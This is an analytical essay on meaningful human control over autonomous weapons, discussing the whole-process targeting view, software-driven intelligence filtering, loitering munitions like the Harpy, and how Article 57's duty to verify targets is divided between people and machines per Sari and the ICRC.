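These writers worked closely together, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Ekelhof attended the 2015 committee's meetings as an observer. Roorda thanks her and Terry Gill, who sat on the committee, for comments on his chapter.

### When software shapes the plan

If most human control lies in planning, automating the planning could remove more of it than automating a missile would. Ekelhof does not argue that planning always keeps people in control.

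She reports an estimate that 85 to 90 percent of targeting is intelligence work. The figure comes from one interview, in May 2017, with an intelligence specialist at the Pentagon, and she does not vouch for it. It is also unclear what the figure measures. If it measures hours, the most important decision could still fall in the other 10 to 15 percent. Still, her description of target development makes it plausible that intelligence staff do most of the work.

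Software was already entering that work when Ekelhof wrote, through Project Maven and lesser-known programs. One American project aimed to find mobile missile launchers and alert analysts whenever their posture changed from harmless to threatening. The software has to learn what normal activity looks like, so it partly defines what counts as a threat. Another project aimed to work out where a photograph was taken. Ekelhof expected the military to automate the analysis of whole target systems next, which would require software that could recommend strategies as well as sort data. No such military software was yet in use.

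None of these programs fires anything, and a person still approves the target. But Ekelhof warns that software that selects which data people see can influence an attack at least as much as software closer to the weapon. Each decision in the chain limits the ones after it, so a commander at the end may have fewer real choices even with the same authority as before.

Suppose a program scans 1,000 sites and shows analysts the 50 that look most suspicious. The analysts reject ten, and the commander rejects another four. People have approved all 36 remaining sites, and the records will show two rounds of human review. But the program made 950 of the 964 rejections, and nobody looked at those sites.

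Leaving a harmless site off the list protects the people there. Civilians are in greater danger when software filters the evidence about a site that stays on the list. If it shows the analyst a clip of armed men at a house but leaves out hours of footage of children playing in the yard, both reviewers may approve the attack in good faith.

This kind of loss is easy to miss because no step officially passes from a person to a machine. Ekelhof thinks Western forces are more likely to lose control through misunderstanding than by choice. She also thinks the same software could give people more control by showing them connections they would have missed.

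Some evidence from before these programs supports her emphasis on the whole process. She cites research by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, which found that reducing civilian casualties from US drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan depended on the entire engagement process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft's features. The research covered remotely piloted drones, so it supports her claim about where mistakes arise but does not test her warning about AI.

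### A promise that covers several steps

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review spreads human control over a process in another way. It promises a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. This covers at least three stages: informing the president, making the decision, and carrying out the order. The promise is stricter than the Dutch wider loop, in which careful planning can make up for the absence of a person later on. It requires a person to take part in every critical action, so a well-trained launch crew could not make up for a fully automatic assessment that an attack was under way.

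How early in the process the promise applies depends on what "critical" means. The promise is hard to keep literally if "critical" includes a satellite's automatic detection of a missile launch. It is workable if "critical" starts with an officer's judgement that the detection is real, but software could still determine what the officer sees, as in Ekelhof's warning.

Whether the promise still stands is unconfirmed. Writing in Providence in November 2024, Chapa described it as current policy, when the administration that made it was still in office. A later administration can replace such a policy without passing a law.

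### Control during an attack

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch approach overly permissive and cite both Roorda and Ekelhof alongside it. They accept that it has some value for deliberate targeting, when people know a target exists and can map it with reasonable certainty. Even then, they want a person to confirm before the attack that nothing important has changed. They find it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting.

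Their main concern is an attack among civilians. A state has a duty of care towards civilians, but if it gives up control at launch, none of its personnel can respond to what happens afterwards. The problem is worst for loitering weapons, because the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold when the weapon finds a target.

The longer a weapon flies before attacking, the more likely it is that the commander's information about the area is out of date. Suppose the area around a radar is empty at launch, and civilian vehicles enter it at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives during a HARM's flight of about 4.5 minutes is 1 − e^(−0.0375), or about 4 percent. For a Harpy that attacks after 2.7 hours, it is 1 − e^(−1.35), or about 74 percent. A vehicle that enters the area will not necessarily be harmed.

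The Dutch advisers answered part of this criticism by arguing that people have used weapons without perfect, current knowledge of the target area since the catapult, and that the ability to redirect or abort an attack in flight is recent. A cruise missile can fly for hours without anyone checking its target again. If this is acceptable, critics have to explain why a loitering weapon is different.

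Unlike a weapon that searches for its target, a cruise missile flies to a place that somebody has assessed. Planners can find out that a bridge is busy in the morning and time the attack for the night. To do the same for a radar whose position they don't know, they would have to assess every place in the search area where it might be.

Roorda would reply that the commander must allow for such changes before launch, if necessary by restricting the weapon to a small area or a short time. This is a good answer for a patch of open sea, but in a town the restrictions might have to be so tight that the weapon would no longer be worth using. Both sides therefore accept that control before launch is more adequate when less can change before impact. Amoroso and Tamburrini still rule out weapons that attack without human involvement after activation, whereas Roorda would leave the judgement to the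 commander.

Amoroso and Tamburrini say human control should prevent unlawful harm when a weapon malfunctions, ensure that somebody can be held responsible, and keep decisions about people's lives with a moral agent. Control during planning can ensure responsibility if records show who approved what. It can arguably keep those decisions with a moral agent, provided that a commander who approves a category of target has really decided about the people in it. It is least effective at preventing harm from malfunctions, because a planner cannot correct one that happens after launch unless the designers have built in a way to stop the weapon.

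Several participants in the Geneva talks have also prioritized the later steps. Estonia and Finland called the final interaction between a person and a weapon before the weapon delivers force "the most critical point". In 2019 the ICRC said that concepts such as "human control in the wider loop" did not adequately capture what the law requires.

### A loop that always contains a person

Another objection is that if the loop is drawn widely enough, it includes a human for any weapon. Even a minefield has a human in the loop in this sense, because someone decided to lay it, chose the place and bought the mines. Supporters of the wider loop come close to admitting this. The Dutch advisers thought it unlikely that any state would want a weapon with no human even in the wider loop, and Roorda called machines running the entire targeting process a disturbing but unrealistic idea.

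If every weapon has a human in the wider loop, the label "human in the loop" cannot distinguish one weapon from another. An official who says that a new drone will always have a human in the loop, and means the wider loop, has not ruled out any design that a state is likely to build.

Supporters can reply that their standard requires more than a person's presence. Roorda says the real question is how well the person who decides to use a weapon has assessed the consequences. The Dutch advisers likewise require an informed, conscious decision. A commander who launches a Harpy without knowing how often it misidentifies signals fails these standards, even though they are in the wider loop.

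This reply works for judging a particular attack or how an armed force prepares its attacks. It does not help a government decide which weapons a treaty covers, because the same Harpy would pass with one commander and fail with another. Supporters of the whole-process view can defend it as a standard for control, but they need another test to determine which weapons are autonomous.

Ekelhof also leaves defensive systems such as the Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome out of her analysis because crews don't use an elaborate targeting process in self-defence. They have less time to plan and fewer policy constraints. She concentrates on deliberate targeting. She says her argument largely applies to dynamic targeting too, but she sets aside the distinct issues that autonomous technology raises there.

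These exclusions are reasonable for a study of planning, but they remove many of the cases that matter most in the dispute. Defensive systems are the most widespread weapons that select and engage targets on their own, and people have the least time to judge in dynamic targeting. A wider account could still include some planning for defence, since somebody decides where to put a Patriot battery, when to use its automatic mode and what it may fire at. The Dutch advisers took this approach in 2021, when they said that far-reaching autonomy might be acceptable for systems that only stop incoming projectiles.

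The boundary of self-defence is also uncertain. Roorda distinguishes self-defence from dynamic targeting, which needs approval from a designated authority, and from combat engagement, in which a unit under attack can respond without asking. He concedes that the boundaries between them are not always easy to identify. If a drone patrol comes under fire and its software attacks the launcher responsible, the force could describe the strike either as dynamic targeting or as a response that needs no approval.

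## Which step the legal duty to verify a target attaches to

Supporters of the selection test and of the whole-process view disagree about where in the chain human control matters most. The law of armed conflict might settle this disagreement if it tied its duties to a single step. The duty most likely to be tied to one step is the duty to verify a target, which is in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I and is also a rule of customary law.

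### What Article 57 requires

People who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. They must also check that no other rule of the protocol forbids the attack. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A missile launcher qualifies by its nature, and a farm shed can qualify by its use, but only while the crew is hiding the launcher in it.

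The word "feasible" makes this a duty of effort. According to Sari, the states negotiating the protocol rejected a draft requiring attackers to *ensure* that their targets were military, because they thought it unrealistic. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the danger to a crew sent to take a second look and the need for drones elsewhere.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker has to be. Norway's manual requires the target to be more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States asks for an honest belief in good faith and rules out "mere speculation". Sari thinks it is wrong to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the harm a mistake could do.

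The duty to verify a target falls on more than one person. When states negotiated the protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that the duty could realistically bind only senior commanders. Britain's manual extends it to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, including a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, and Sari says most states now take this broader view.

The duty to verify a target continues after the target is approved. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that staff must keep reassessing a target until the attack, even after it has been put on an approved list.

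### Four elements of verification

Sari divides verification into four elements. For the mobile missile launcher at the edge of a wood, they would be:

1. Gathering information. A drone films the vehicle, and analysts collect what else they know about the area.
2. Assessing its reliability. Somebody asks how clear and recent the pictures are, and whether the enemy uses decoys.
3. Legal characterization. Somebody concludes that the vehicle is a military objective and that no rule forbids attacking it.
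4. Singling out the target, which Sari calls individuation. Somebody confirms that the vehicle in the bombsight is the one that the first three elements were about.

The fourth element follows from Sari's main claim, that the duty concerns the particular person or object under attack, not the category it belongs to. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked". An operator can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry.

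Courts have read the law similarly. In a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In another case, the tribunal's appeal judges did not accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful. That reasoning matters for any weapon whose user can name only an area and a type of target.

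In NATO's deliberate targeting, different people perform the four elements at different times. Staff gather information while they discover and develop a target, test the intelligence during quality control, and make the legal characterization at validation. They base that characterization on a folder of documents, possibly weeks before the strike. The crew completes the fourth element by positively identifying the target just before attacking it.

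In dynamic targeting, the "find" and "fix" steps supply the information, and tracking keeps the identification valid while the vehicle moves. The legal decision falls in the "target" step. In both processes, no single step fulfils the duty to verify. People fulfil it only once they have linked the information from earlier steps to the specific object the weapon will attack. If the weapon still has to find that object when people activate it, they cannot have finished verifying it.

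### Two divisions of the work

Sari compares two configurations, the Harpy and one that uses the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that can learn to recognise types of target from their appearance. In standard use, a pilot assigns a target to each SPICE-250. Rafael has said that the user's rules determine whether the weapon may attack something else if it cannot find that target, and that automatic selection of a second target might come as an upgrade.

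For his comparison, Sari assumes a more independent version. People send it to look for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose locations they don't know. It ranks what it finds, divides the attack among several targets and tracks each one until impact.

| Element | Harpy | Independent munition modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of radar signatures. The weapon detects transmissions in its area. | People build the target profiles. The weapon searches its area and detects candidates. |
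| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence. The weapon compares each signal with the library. | People set the required confidence. The weapon classifies each candidate by learned features. |
| Legal characterization | People decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. | People decide beforehand which types of equipment are military objectives. |
| Singling out the target | The weapon picks a matching radar and dives at it. | The weapon ranks the candidates by criteria that people wrote, tracks its choice and confirms the match. |

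The rows divide in roughly the same way, but the second weapon performs more of the task itself. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its transmission, which is also what puts the radar in the target category. The second weapon relies on learned features, such as the outline of a gun barrel, that stand in for the legally relevant ones. It also has to keep tracking the right object between detection and impact, whereas the Harpy attacks as soon as it has a match. If the second weapon could adjust its own profiles or confidence threshold, it would start to change the legal characterization that people had made.

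Setting a confidence threshold does not complete the second element either. Suppose the munition recognises 95 percent of self-propelled guns and mistakes 1 percent of civilian trucks for guns. In an area with 10 guns and 20 trucks, it will flag about 9.5 guns and 0.2 trucks, so a match is correct 98 percent of the time. With 1,000 trucks, it will flag about 10 of them, and slightly more than half of its matches will be wrong. The second case would fail even Norway's "more likely than not" standard, with the same software. The person who activates the weapon therefore has to know what else is in the area.

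### When to judge proportionality

The law also has a proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Sari argues that nobody can complete this comparison without a verified target. A radar on an empty hill and an identical radar beside a block of flats belong to the same category, but attacking the second could kill many more people. He concludes that the rule applies only after activation for a weapon that chooses its own target.

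The same goes for some other precautions. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. With an independent munition, this choice arises only after the munition has found several candidates, and by then no person is choosing.

Sari sees three ways for commanders to comply:

- The weapon can send what it has found to a person, who makes the judgement. This requires a working link and slows the attack.
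- The weapon can make the judgement itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI cannot yet weigh lives against military advantage in context.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This demands less of the software but severely limits the weapon's use, and there are few places where a strike would endanger no civilian object at all.

Sari probably goes too far in saying that the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has selected a target. The rule concerns harm that "may be expected", and a commander can have expectations about targets that nobody has found yet. The difficulty is judging proportionality across a range of possible strikes.

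Suppose a radar is equally likely to be at any of 40 sites. A strike would harm nobody at 39 of them, but at the other it would kill 20 people in a block of flats. The expected toll is half a death, which a commander might consider proportionate for an air-defence radar. But a strike at the site with the flats may be plainly excessive, and a weapon that senses only radar signals cannot distinguish that site from the others.

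### The ICRC's answer

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that, before activating a weapon, people must ensure that every strike it could carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. They must also allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. The commander in the example therefore could not rely on the average, and would have to keep the weapon away from the block of flats or not launch it.

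The ICRC starts from the premise that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person has to decide whether an object is a military objective. Since nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated, people must make these decisions beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, and compares this with the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply as soon as someone lays the mine.

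A person can realistically assess every possible strike only if there are few of them. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It would ban those that target people, partly because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one can produce much the same sensor data.

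The only objects the ICRC would allow as targets are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Their status is less likely to change between activation and impact than the status of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. Earlier Geneva texts contained this restriction, but the draft report for the group's last session did not. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states in August to restore it.

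This restriction also fits Sari's four elements. In both of his configurations, people can make the legal characterization beforehand because the targets are military by nature. If the munition were searching for buses that carry soldiers, people could approve the category, but the machine would have to determine how each bus was being used. The machine would then carry out most of the third element, as well as the fourth.

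The ICRC thinks human responsibility continues after launch. Attackers have to keep gathering information during the attack where feasible, and Article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The ICRC therefore wants people to be able to monitor these weapons and switch them off. Weapons that do not allow this would need a way to destroy or disable themselves.

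### Who may do the verifying

Sari agrees that the duty binds people but denies that they must perform every task it involves. In his view, the ICRC cannot cleanly separate technical tasks from legal ones. When a Harpy compares a signal with its library, it helps establish whether this particular object is a military objective, which is what Article 57 requires somebody to verify.

Sari argues that if only people may make the legal determinations, and one of them concerns an object that the weapon has yet to find, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it would restrict many autonomous weapons without banning them. He thinks the ICRC should instead accept that a machine may do part of the verifying.

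The ICRC could reply that the legal judgement consists of establishing, before launch, that anything capable of triggering a strike is a lawful target. Matching a signal would then be a purely technical task, because every possible match would be lawful. This reply works in a desert where the only transmitters are hostile radars, but not where a gun and a civilian truck could both trigger the weapon, because the software's choice between them would determine whether the attack was lawful. The ICRC calls activating the weapon in such a place an indiscriminate attack. Its position is therefore consistent, but it confines autonomous weapons to places where their choice of target doesn't affect whether the attack is lawful. Sari would allow them elsewhere if they could tell the gun from the truck reliably enough.

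Sari notes that the French text of Article 57 refers to "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque" ("those who prepare or decide an attack"), which he thinks need not mean only human beings. This is weak evidence about delegation if, as he also holds, the obligations remain with people. His point about doubt is stronger. The protocol presumes that a person or object is civilian if there is doubt, and a weapon that holds fire below a set level of confidence applies this presumption, provided that a reasonable commander would accept the level.

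Somebody still has to choose that level of certainty. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, notes that much of targeting law relies on open standards, such as what a "reasonable commander" would do, whereas software needs precise parameters. Delegating verification to software therefore shifts some of the human judgement to the people who turn the standard into a number, perhaps years before the attack. They must do this even though national manuals disagree about how much certainty the law requires.

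In practice, the two positions overlap because of the word "feasible". Sari says that people must take part in verification if they can do it with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. The ICRC says that an attacker cannot blame an autonomous weapon's limits for a missed precaution if another available weapon would have made that precaution feasible. On either view, a force that could show each target to an operator without losing the military advantage would struggle to justify using a weapon that finds and attacks targets without one.

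Sari and the ICRC disagree about what to do when a human check would take too long. Sari would then let a machine perform all four elements, as long as it could verify targets to the required certainty and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. The ICRC would still require people to judge the possible strikes in advance.

The Geneva texts do not resolve the dispute. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", and the June 2026 version kept those words. Sari notes that the phrase could mean that a person must make the assessment, or only that a person must answer for it.

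Another reason to keep people close to the strike would hold even if machines verified targets perfectly. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) observe that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a soldier who sees an enemy in his sights may decide to spare him. They fear that an autonomous weapon would systematically use all the force the law allows. Their argument for human control is moral and does not depend on Article 57, but it bears on when a person makes the decision. An operator can refuse to launch a Harpy, but after launching it can no longer choose to spare a particular radar and its crew.

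### A division of work to check

Article 57 sets a task that people must complete before force reaches the target, and leaves them considerable freedom in how they divide it. It does not make any one step decisive for classifying weapons. Singling out the target comes closest, because it is the last element of the task and the one that a Harpy's operators cannot perform. The Pentagon's definitions and subparagraph A also draw their line at this step, the choice of the specific target. But the law does not forbid a weapon merely because the weapon makes that choice.

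The duty also applies when a person makes the final choice. If the officers' accounts of Lavender are accurate, a reviewer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male did almost nothing to check whether the evidence against him was reliable. Unless someone else had checked it, the attack could breach Article 57 even with a human in the loop. The pilot who bombs a compound through thick cloud may check even less, but the attack can be lawful if others have verified the compound and kept the intelligence current.

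A military lawyer could use the four elements as a checklist for either attack, or for a Harpy mission. The lawyer would need to know who or what performed each element, on what information, how long before impact, and whether a person could feasibly have done it better. A step allocation covers only the first of these questions, and only in part, because "fix: out" could mean either that the software matched a radar signal or that it judged who was on a bus.
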